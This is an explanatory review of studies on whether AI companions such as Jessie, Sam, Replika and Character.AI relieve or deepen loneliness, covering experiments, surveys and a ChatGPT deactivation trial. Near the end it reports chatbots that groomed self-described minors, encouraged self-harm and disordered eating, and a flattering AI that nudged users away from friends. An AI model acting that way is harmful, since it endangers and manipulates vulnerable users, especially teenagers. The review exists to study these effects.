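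People who chatted with the AI companion Jessie felt less lonely and disconnected than they had predicted. On a combined measure, they predicted a score of 44 and reported 34, while people who chatted with another participant predicted their feelings fairly accurately. This may be one more reason why people who have never tried an AI companion don't want one.

Other short experiments have had conflicting results on whether talking to a person helps more. Folk, Yu and Dunn, in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human. How they felt afterwards depended on how supportive the reply was, not on who they thought had sent it. But Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026), in *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting*, randomly assigned 297 people to talk to a person, talk to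 a chatbot or do neither, and found that talking to a person reduced loneliness more than talking to a chatbot did. Their conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much more.

### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues think the chats with Jessie relieved loneliness because people felt heard, meaning that their partner seemed to understand them and respond with attention and respect. They tested this by having 1,381 people chat for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points (d = 0.30). An assistant that gave formal, unemotional replies reduced it by 2.1 points (d = 0.07). A chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no difference. On a 100-point scale of feeling heard, the companion scored 71, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12.

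The companion reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than the assistant did, and in a mediation analysis, feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 of those points. How well people thought the chatbot performed, for example at keeping track of the conversation, mattered much less.

All three chatbots ran on the same model, so this is good evidence that a chatbot's manner makes a difference. It is weaker evidence that feeling heard is the reason, because people rated how heard they felt in the same few minutes as they rated their loneliness, and someone who has just enjoyed a warm chat will probably give cheerful answers to both. The experiment also had no human partner. Yin and colleagues found that people felt equally heard by an AI and by a human stranger when they knew which was which, as one would expect if both relieve loneliness equally.

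*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports a further check which suggests that other ways of confiding or being distracted would not have worked as well. In a talk described in Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas said that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling, which also lets people confide, and more than YouTube, which also distracts them.

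### Two weeks with Sam or a fellow student

In the trial where a chatbot helped students no more than a one-sentence diary did, another group texted a human partner. Ruo-Ning Li and Elizabeth Dunn, psychologists at the University of British Columbia, ran the trial with Dunigan Folk, Abhay Singh and Lyle Ungar. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many people have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones.

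The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student on the messaging app Discord, and others chatted there with Sam, an AI "friend". The rest wrote one sentence about their day. Everyone completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, before the trial and again on day 15.

The researchers wanted Sam to be as good a friend as a chatbot could be. Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that they drew on decades of research into what makes a friend supportive. They instructed Sam to acknowledge and validate feelings, be enthusiastic about good news and ask follow-up questions. Computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania gave it a memory, so it could ask about a barbecue the student had mentioned three days earlier. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini,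 which was a small, cheap model even then.

Students had to send only one message a day but typically sent eight to ten, whichever partner they had, so they don't seem to have found Sam dull. The table shows the loneliness results reported in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* and, from what Li told Hepburn, the share of students who kept going during an optional extra week.

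| Daily task | Fall in loneliness | Kept going afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Texting a fellow student | about 9% | 33% of pairs |
| Chatting with Sam | about 2% | 14% |
| Writing one sentence | about 2% | 3% |

A 9% fall is modest, as it would lower a student's loneliness score from 40 to about 36. But Li points out that loneliness is usually quite stable, and the students achieved this with a few texts a day. They also felt less isolated and were in a better mood overall, neither of which was true of the students with Sam. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that about a third of the students who texted a person exchanged contact details.

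Students reported less negative mood after chatting with the chatbot Sam than after writing their sentence, according to UBC Psychology. But they were no less lonely by the end of the study.

### Relief that doesn't add up

De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt within minutes of a chat, while Li and colleagues asked the day after two weeks of chats ended. An AI could easily relieve someone's loneliness each evening without making them any less lonely after two weeks.

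In a week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard, 314 people chatted for 15 minutes a day with an improved version of the AI companion Jessie, which ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. Another 362 people only answered the loneliness questions each day. Loneliness fell during the chats every day, from an average of 36.6 to 30.7 (d = 0.20), and the team concluded that the companion consistently reduced loneliness over the week.

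The chatbot users' average loneliness score before a chat was 36.6. People who never chatted averaged 37 on day two, 35 on day three and 33 on day five. So the chatbot users were about as lonely as everyone else before their next conversation, and most of the previous day's relief had apparently gone. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster among the chatbot users. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily questions themselves caring. In the published version they call the reductions "momentary", which is a better description.

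Novelty may also explain some of the difference. Loneliness fell most sharply on the first day, then by smaller, roughly equal amounts on each of the next six. A single-session experiment therefore measures only the first day, when a chatbot helps most. But the later drops didn't keep shrinking, so people weren't simply getting bored of Jessie.

Li called Sam "a digital painkiller" because it soothed the symptom for a while but left the loneliness unchanged. Guingrich and Graziano's 21-day trial, in which Replika changed loneliness no more than word games did, is consistent with this. Other results suggest that AI use may increase loneliness. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that loneliness rose among French adults who chatted with an AI for four weeks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), loneliness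 fell among people who gave up AI for two weeks.

The students' gain from texting each other may not last either. They filled in the final questionnaire as soon as the two weeks were over, so the trial doesn't show whether they were still less lonely by the end of term.

### A partner who can become a friend

The human partners in the two experiments also had very different things to offer. Online workers who chat for 15 minutes will never hear from each other again, so the human partner in that experiment offered little more than pleasant replies, which a chatbot is good at giving. The students' partners were on the same campus, with the same lectures to talk about and the same weekends free, and could become real friends.

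Acquaintances can also introduce people to others. Sociologists call these loose connections weak ties, and people often hear about a party or a study group through them. Li contrasts them with a chatbot, which "exists in the digital vacuum". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) accepts that an AI companion and a stranger can bring comparable relief, but suggests that human peers might offer something extra by connecting people to wider social networks.

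If that is the explanation, texting mattered mainly because it led to something else. The trial doesn't show whether the texting itself also helped. Petrova points out that the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began, which may have created some trust that Sam's users had no chance to develop. One way to test whether the texting itself helped would be to pair students with someone at a university in another country. If their loneliness fell just as much, most of the benefit must have come from the conversation. If it fell less, the prospect of meeting for coffee probably mattered.

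### Having something to give

Li favors reciprocity as the explanation. She said a chatbot may give its users plenty of support, but they "never have the chance to give something back". On this view, being looked after only partly relieves loneliness, because people also need to feel that they matter, and they feel this when someone else needs them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* makes a similar argument about compromise and sacrifice in close relationships.

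The researchers had a GPT model rate the empathy in about 2,000 daily conversations. Sam, a GPT-based chatbot, showed much more empathy than the human partners did, but students showed far less empathy towards Sam than towards one another. The first result needs some caution, because a GPT model may give higher ratings to text written by another GPT model. This bias is less likely to affect the second result, since students wrote all the messages being compared.

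Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found a similar reluctance to invest in an AI. Their 492 participants, also students, spent 15 minutes taking turns with a partner to answer questions that, in most groups, became increasingly personal. The partner's answers were prepared in advance, some by people and some by an AI. When the researchers presented the partner as human, the AI's answers made people feel closer than the human answers did, apparently because the AI revealed more about itself. When they presented the partner as an AI, people felt less close and wrote shorter replies. The study measured closeness after 15 minutes, not relief from loneliness, and no partner was really listening in any of the groups. But the shorter replies suggest that people hold back when they think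 nobody is listening.

This doesn't prove that giving support made the students less lonely. Students who liked their partner probably became both kinder and less lonely, without the kindness making them less lonely. Another possible explanation, which Li mentions, is that students in the same situation can say "me too" and mean it. A homesick student may get more from a short reply from another homesick student than from three sympathetic paragraphs from Sam.

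Researchers could test whether reciprocity matters by changing the chatbot. Some companions already express needs of their own, and users do comfort them. If reciprocity is what counts, a Sam that sometimes said it was having a bad day and asked for advice should relieve loneliness better than one that only listened. If people have to believe that their help does somebody good, the change would make no difference and might annoy them.

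### What the other groups were doing

How much a chatbot seems to relieve loneliness depends on what it is compared with. Sitting alone without a phone for 15 minutes made people about 5 points lonelier, so almost any activity would look good by comparison. YouTube is a fairer comparison because many people would watch it anyway. Loneliness fell by 3 points in the YouTube group, but the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = .064). With 37 people, the result doesn't settle whether YouTube helps a little or not at all.

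The comparison with a chatbot that could do only grammar and sums shows that typing to a machine isn't enough to relieve loneliness. But that chatbot refused to discuss most topics people might want to talk about, so using it for 15 minutes was probably tiresome. In the week-long experiment, the comparison group spent about a minute and a half a day answering questions, while the chatbot group spent 20 minutes chatting. The experiment can therefore show that chatting relieves loneliness more than answering a questionnaire does, but not that it works better than 20 minutes of another enjoyable activity. More people also dropped out of the chatbot group (23% against 14%), and those who stayed may have liked the chatbot more than those who left. De Freitas and colleagues found similar results when they included the dropouts.

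Students in Li and colleagues' diary group wrote only one sentence a day, which is a reasonable stand-in for doing nothing in particular. Their result also changed by 2%, so the 2% change among students who chatted with Sam could be what happens to anyone over two weeks of term. This doesn't show that chatting with Sam is only as good as keeping a proper journal, which might have done more. The trial also had no group without a task, so neither change can be read as a benefit.

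Participants in all these experiments also knew which activity they were doing, and could often guess what the researchers hoped to find. Asking about loneliness before and after a chat makes the guess easier. De Freitas and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the experiment with 713 people and asking only afterwards. The companion group was still 11 points less lonely than the group with the limited chatbot (d = 0.40).

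### Whether first-year students are like other lonely people

New university students were a sensible group to study, but an unusual one. They are surrounded by hundreds of people their own age who also want friends, so a random partner is more likely than usual to be good company and easy to meet. Most students in the trial weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little room for a chatbot to help, although the human partners did help.

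Dunn thinks companions might be more valuable to people with fewer chances to meet others, such as elderly adults. De Freitas and colleagues found that lonelier people gained more from a chatbot, but some of this difference may be a statistical effect, because people who score unusually high on loneliness once tend to score lower the next time, even without a chatbot. Their participants were American adults aged about 40 on average, and they did not recruit people for being lonely.

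There is little evidence on isolated older people, and most of it concerns robots. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes one two-month study in which 30 older adults living alone with a care robot became less lonely than 30 without one, and another that found no statistically significant improvement. In a New York pilot, nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told Fortune that a chatbot has some value but can't replace the richness of human relationships.

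None of these studies gave older people a human partner for comparison. For someone who can't leave home, a regular phone call is a more realistic alternative to an AI companion than a friendly classmate is. De Freitas and colleagues cite a programme in which trained callers phoned people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and made them less lonely over four weeks. A trial that gave some housebound people those calls and others an AI companion would test a choice that families and health services face.

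## Does longer use make people lonelier, or do lonely people use it more?

Both are probably true, though the evidence is better that lonely people use chatbots more. It is much harder to establish whether months of use then make them lonelier, because researchers have rarely assigned people at random to use a companion for that long or go without one. In the clearest experiment, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but most of them had been using ChatGPT for work, not company.

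Trials with a human partner are too short to settle the question. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) followed students for two weeks in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. In one recent American study of Character.AI users, about half had already been on the app for over a year when the study began.

### Why lonely users don't prove much

A survey that finds many lonely people among users of AI companions can't show that the companions made them lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to use companions, just as people with bad knees are more likely to use walking sticks.

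Time with a companion may replace time with friends, which researchers call displacement. A companion could also put people off their friends, as a flattering AI slightly did in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. But lonely people may also turn to companions for company, which researchers call compensation. Or a divorce, an illness or a move to a new city may make someone lonely and also lead them to start using a companion. All of this can happen to one person. A man whose marriage ends might download a companion because he is lonely, enjoy it, stop going to his weekly quiz night and end up lonelier still.

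Surveys of current users also miss people who have stopped using the app. If a companion gives a shy student the confidence to make friends, she may well delete the app, and the next survey won't include her. The remaining users will look lonelier on average even if the app has harmed none of them.

Following the same people over time can show whether their loneliness or their use changed first. Random assignment helps more because it also accounts for differences nobody thought to measure.

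### One survey of Character.AI users

The best-known survey is the weakest on this question. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 people in the United States who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Of these, 244 also donated their chats, which contained 413,509 messages. The study measured wellbeing by averaging each person's answers to six statements about life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, support from others and belonging.

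When asked their main reason for using the app, 11.8% of participants chose companionship, but 51.1% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Companionship users had lower wellbeing than other users, whether they were identified by their main reason or by how they described the chatbot. The table shows the size of that gap and how it changed for users who scored one standard deviation higher on three other measures. A minus sign in the lower rows means that the gap grew.

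| | Companionship as main reason | Chatbot described as a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing compared with other users | −0.47 | −0.32 |
| Change in gap with more intensive use | −0.30 | 0.01 |
| Change in gap with more self-disclosure | −0.38 | −0.11 |
| Change in gap with more close friends and relatives | 0.07 | 0.01 |

These figures are points on the wellbeing scale, which seems to run from 1 to 7, and are adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and time on the app. The gap of 0.47 is as large as the one between single people and people with a partner in the same analysis. Among the people who donated chats, those with a larger share of companionship conversations also had lower wellbeing.

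But people who used chatbots more intensively had higher wellbeing (0.26), the opposite of what one would expect if time with a chatbot made people lonelier. However, the intensity score combines daily use with the number of chatbots someone talks to and questions about emotional connection and how far chatbots have become part of daily life. Cheerful people may give higher answers to such questions. Among the donors, intensity had no clear link with wellbeing.

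In Zhang and colleagues' data, heavy users who came to Character.AI for companionship had about the same wellbeing as light users who came for companionship. Each step up in intensity went with 0.29 more points of wellbeing among people who came for other reasons, but with 0.29 − 0.30 = −0.01 points, almost no difference, among those who came for companionship. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the more intense the companionship use, the lower the wellbeing, but their coefficients show only that heavy companionship users lacked the advantage that other heavy users had.

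Self-disclosure, meaning willingness to share personal thoughts and feelings with a chatbot, did go with lower wellbeing among companionship users (the same sum gives 0.07 − 0.38 = −0.31). Confiding in people usually goes with better wellbeing, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that confiding in a chatbot may leave users more vulnerable because the chatbot can't reciprocate.

This is also where reverse causation seems most likely, because people with more troubles have more to confide. About 61% of the conversations with a lot of personal disclosure concerned emotional distress, and 18% concerned suicidal thoughts. The people who wrote those messages were probably less happy than everyone else, whatever the chatbot had done for them. The results for intensity and self-disclosure also depend on the 11.8% of people, about 133, who named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot.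 Neither result was significant when the researchers counted everyone who described their chatbot as a companion.

Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* reports that users with few friends "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". But a survey that questions people once can't show how they felt before, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause.

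### Replika users before and after

Reddit lets researchers see what people wrote before they had a companion. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found 3,451 people who had posted phrases such as "my Replika" in a forum about the app. They collected everything these people wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

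The researchers needed similar people who hadn't taken up a companion for comparison. One group came from forums about Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant, voice assistants that people use for tasks. Another came from forums about films and cute animals. People in this second group had no starting date, so the researchers gave each of them an invented one.

The researchers then estimated how likely each person was to take up Replika, based on how often the person posted, which words they used and how much of their writing suggested loneliness, depression or anxiety. They compared only people with similar likelihoods, which left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 voice assistant users and 6,770 other Reddit users.

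Finally, they used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among Replika users) − (change among similar people)

Suppose the share of Replika users' posts that expressed loneliness rose from 4% before they started using it to 6% afterwards, while the share among similar people who didn't use it rose from 4% to 5%. The estimated effect of using Replika would be one percentage point, because non-users' share also rose by one point.

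The results were mixed. Compared with similar people, Replika users came to write with more emotion and to focus more on other people. But they also expressed more grief, and more of their language suggested loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

The method is much better than a single survey, but it depends on software that judged loneliness from words and short phrases. The researchers trained the software on posts from a forum for lonely people, and it was about 90% accurate in tests. But it could misread a post like "I was so lonely before I met my Replika", which uses that forum's vocabulary to say that the writer feels better. Such posts are common in the Replika forums, so if the analysis counted what people wrote there, it could have made them look lonelier than they were.

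The grief is also hard to interpret because the period covers the 2023 changes to Replika, after which some users mourned their companions. Their grief would still be an effect of having a companion, but it would come from losing the companion rather than using it.

Someone's first post in a Replika forum doesn't show when they started using the app. They may have used it for months and joined the forum when something went wrong. People may also take up a companion just after a death or a break-up, and matching them on older posts can't account for such a recent event. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method accounts for fixed differences between people but can't fully account for outside events.

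The team also interviewed 15 companion users, who were moderately lonely according to a short questionnaire. Some had gained confidence with other people or found a safe place to express themselves, while others described relying on the companion too much or withdrawing from people. Yuan and colleagues found that the risks changed as the relationship deepened, so people may report different effects in their first month of use than in their second year.

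### Asking the same people again

Folk and Dunn, two of the psychologists behind the texting trial, followed a much larger group for longer. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) reports on more than 2,000 adults. They lived in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and answered the same questions four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. At each survey, between 26% and 30% of them used chatbots socially, PsyPost reports.

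Repeated surveys let researchers check whether a change in one answer comes before a change in another. Folk and Dunn found that when people used chatbots more for company, their loneliness later increased. They also found that people who felt less connected to others later used chatbots more.

Increased use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more use, but use didn't predict feeling more disconnected. News reports have presented these findings as a vicious circle, but that would be more convincing if both patterns had appeared on the same measure.

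A reasonable explanation for the mismatch is that a single question may pick up feelings that change from month to month, while people's sense of having friends and belonging somewhere may take more than a year to shift. But the mismatch could also be due to chance, because Folk and Dunn were looking for patterns, not testing a prediction they had fixed in advance. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

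Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that she found it intuitive that loneliness leads people to chatbots, but more surprising that chatbots might "potentially exacerbate feelings of loneliness". She was right to say "potentially", because something that happened between surveys, such as a break-up, could have made people lonelier and led them to use a chatbot at about the same time.

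Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, questioned 1,182 people who already used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots.

Among the 331 people who kept using chatbots, the number who described theirs in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for company a year later (β = 0.32, where β is a change in standard deviations). Companionship can therefore develop from use that began as entertainment or curiosity, so classifying users by why they signed up may miss many who end up with a companion.

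Zhang and colleagues concluded that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing. Their model can be written, leaving out age, gender and similar adjustments, as

later use = a × earlier use

later wellbeing = r × earlier wellbeing + b × later use + c × earlier use

Here c is the direct link between how much someone used chatbots at the start and how they felt a year later. For intensity of use, c was −0.03, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The indirect link, a × b, runs through how much the person still used chatbots a year later, and it was also −0.03 (p = .025). The two add up to −0.06, so someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average at the start would have ended up about 0.06 standard deviations lower in wellbeing, too little for most people to notice.

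The researchers then tested whether chatbot use displaces time with other people. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link between chatbot use and wellbeing of about −0.02. Once the models accounted for time spent with people, chatbot use had no significant link with wellbeing, as one would expect if displacement were the main problem.

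But Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey, and they hadn't asked about time with people a year earlier, so they can't tell whether users saw less of their friends because of the chatbot. A woman who saw less of her closest friend because the friend had moved abroad that year would fit the pattern as well as one who had stayed at home to chat with the bot.

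Average scores fell between the surveys on all six wellbeing questions, with the largest drop in people's sense of belonging in their community (4.50 to 3.82). The study had no comparison group of non-users, so it can't show whether using Character.AI caused the fall. The study also lost 63% of its participants, mainly because they had left the website where they were recruited. The people who came back had started with lower wellbeing than those who didn't, so some of the fall may only reflect who answered. They had also used chatbots less intensively, so the results probably apply less to the heaviest users than to moderate ones. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but only using what they had measured.

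### What the MIT and OpenAI trial randomised

Many people cite a four-week trial, published in 2025 by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, as proof that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, about 11 each per day. The researchers randomly assigned people to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an engaging one, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

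None of these assignments made a significant difference to any of the outcomes. People who used the chatbot more had consistently worse results, whichever version they had. But the extra use was their own choice, so this finding has the same weakness as a survey. People may chat for longer during a lonely month, which would produce this pattern even if the chatbot did no harm.

The trial suggests that, over four weeks, a warmer voice or more personal topics matter less than many people expect. It couldn't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because every group used one. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive were more dependent on it, but again the researchers hadn't assigned these differences, so the trial can't show whether they caused the dependence.

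The obvious next step would be to randomise how much people use chatbots, but this is difficult. A researcher can ask some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for an hour, but many will return to the amount they prefer. People who dislike chatbots may also drop out of the one-hour group.

In the experiment described earlier, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomised how relationship-seeking the AI was. Signs of attachment varied with that level, but *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* lists the study among those that found limited evidence of changes in wider wellbeing. So people may become attached to an AI within weeks without becoming noticeably happier or unhappier.

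Studies that gave people an AI have had different results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week study in which college students who received a companion designed for wellness had better emotional and general wellbeing than students who didn't. In the French study that Osmonbekov reported, loneliness rose over four weeks. The AI's purpose may matter. Dora Zhao, one of the Stanford researchers, told the university that Character.AI's companions "are designed to promote engagement", so a program designed to improve students' wellbeing is a poor guide to the effects of those companions.

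### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports an experiment in which Dora Zhao and her colleagues took ChatGPT away from people who already used it for at least 15 minutes a day. This design avoids the problem of getting people to use a chatbot.

Between May and July 2026, researchers randomly assigned 625 people in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Participants who complied received a bonus of $80 for two weeks or $5.71 for one day.

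Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = .028). If the groups started out equally lonely, a difference of that size would mean that about 54% of the two-week group ended up less lonely than the average person in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw other people in person more often (β = 0.18) and felt slightly better supported (0.10). The gap in daily contact with other people widened over the two weeks. Both groups spent similar amounts of time working.

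Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Some had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT, and a practical question can lead to a longer conversation. But participants mentioned turning to people in this way in only 7.7% of the comments, and in 42% they said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

Expectations could explain part of the result, since participants knew whether they were giving up AI for a day or a fortnight, and many people believe a break from technology is good for them. An $80 bonus could also put people in a better frame of mind. Either of these would probably have improved mood as well, but the experiment found no significant change in mood or wider wellbeing. This makes the loneliness result somewhat more believable, because loneliness changed alongside the things one would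 expect to affect it.

The dropout rates are a bigger concern. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group failed to finish, perhaps because the one-day group had so little payment still to come. If contented people were more likely to leave, the one-day group would look lonelier than it should. The researchers found similar results when they adjusted for dropout.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, even though everyone had been free to use AI again. The two-week group said they were using it less, but among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, actual use didn't differ significantly between the groups. People may have kept up the habit of asking each other for help, or stayed in touch with those they had begun to see more often. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that the benefit grew.

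The experiment's comparison of long-standing and newer users comes closest to testing the effect of long use. Giving up ChatGPT reduced loneliness more, relative to the one-day group, among people who had had an account for longer. How many minutes they had spent on it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more of what they do. But people chose when to start using ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

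These findings provide little evidence about AI companions. Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection came up in only 3.2% of the collected conversations. All participants had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone in love with a chatbot might have refused.

Losing a companion would probably feel different too. A Replika user who can't open the app might phone her sister instead, and her loneliness might then fall further than it did for ChatGPT users. Another might grieve for the companion, as some users did after the 2023 changes, and have nobody to phone. We would learn far more from a trial of this kind with users attached to their companions than from another survey, but it would risk distressing the most isolated of them, and the researchers would need a plan to help them.

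### Who fares worse

Averages may hide opposite effects on different people. Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen (who also worked on the Reddit study) and Liu Nan published *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they argue that people with plenty of friends can use a companion for practice, while isolated people use it as a substitute for friends. If so, isolated people, who most need human company, stand to lose more than others.

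*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes early research on online social networks suggesting that "the rich get richer", because people with many friends gain most from new ways of communicating. The compensation view suggests instead that people who lack company will be more open to finding it in an AI. Both could be true, if isolated people are more willing to try AI companions and well-connected people benefit more from them. But the paper also cites evidence that a lack of company has little or no direct link to whether people start using an AI companion.

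Zhang and colleagues' 2025 survey allows a rough test of both ideas. The researchers asked people how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters. People with fewer confidants were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but only by about three percentage points per standard deviation. They were also more willing to confide in a chatbot, but they didn't use chatbots any more intensively.

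The survey gives much less support to the idea that companionship use goes with especially low wellbeing in isolated people. According to the preprint's summary, companionship use went with lower wellbeing particularly when people lacked strong human support. But the wellbeing gap between companionship users and others barely changed with the number of close friends and relatives, and the changes weren't significant (last row of the table). Isolated users had lower wellbeing, as isolated people generally do, and using a chatbot for companionship didn't make up for it.

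The 2025 figures on intensity of use go against the inequality argument. More intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing on average, and more strongly among people with fewer friends. The coefficients imply a gain of about 0.35 points for someone one standard deviation below the average number of close ties, and about 0.13 for someone one standard deviation above it. However, Stanford's summary of the journal version reports that intense use among people with small networks was associated with poor wellbeing, most strongly when they wanted companionship. These conflicting findings make it hard to design a policy for isolated users.

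Other research suggests that hours spent with a companion are a poor predictor of loneliness. One survey-based model explained about half of the variation in users' loneliness. In that model, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low), a small social network and problematic use predicted loneliness, but use itself did not directly predict it. The researchers also identified seven kinds of user, and some seemed to gain social confidence while others seemed at risk of becoming more isolated.

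De Freitas and colleagues found that lonelier people got more relief from a single conversation, although part of that may have been a statistical effect. An isolated person could get the most comfort from an AI companion each evening and still be harmed most by it over a year, for instance if the comfort made them less likely to call anyone. No study has tracked both the evening relief and the yearly change in the same isolated people.

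### Teenagers

Most of this research covers adults. Zhang and colleagues' follow-up included only people aged 18 or over, as did the MIT and OpenAI trial, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. Evidence on teenagers' long-term use comes largely from their own accounts. In the Reddit posts studied in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, some teenagers said they found comfort in companions and used them to work out who they were. Others said that a companion had replaced friends or disrupted their schoolwork. These posts can't show how common such problems are.

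In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The ruling didn't establish what caused his death, because at that stage a court takes the allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Other families have since brought similar cases. Zhang and colleagues cite news investigations of Character.AI chatbots that groomed users who said they were underage, and of others that encouraged self-harm and disordered eating. Such behaviour is dangerous even if it rarely leads to a death. But lawsuits can't establish how common severe harm is, because children whose chats were harmless don't appear in them. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know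 how many minors use companions and how many of them come to serious harm, and then compare them with similar minors who don't use one. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, since a teenager who is already in despair may be more likely to seek out a chatbot.
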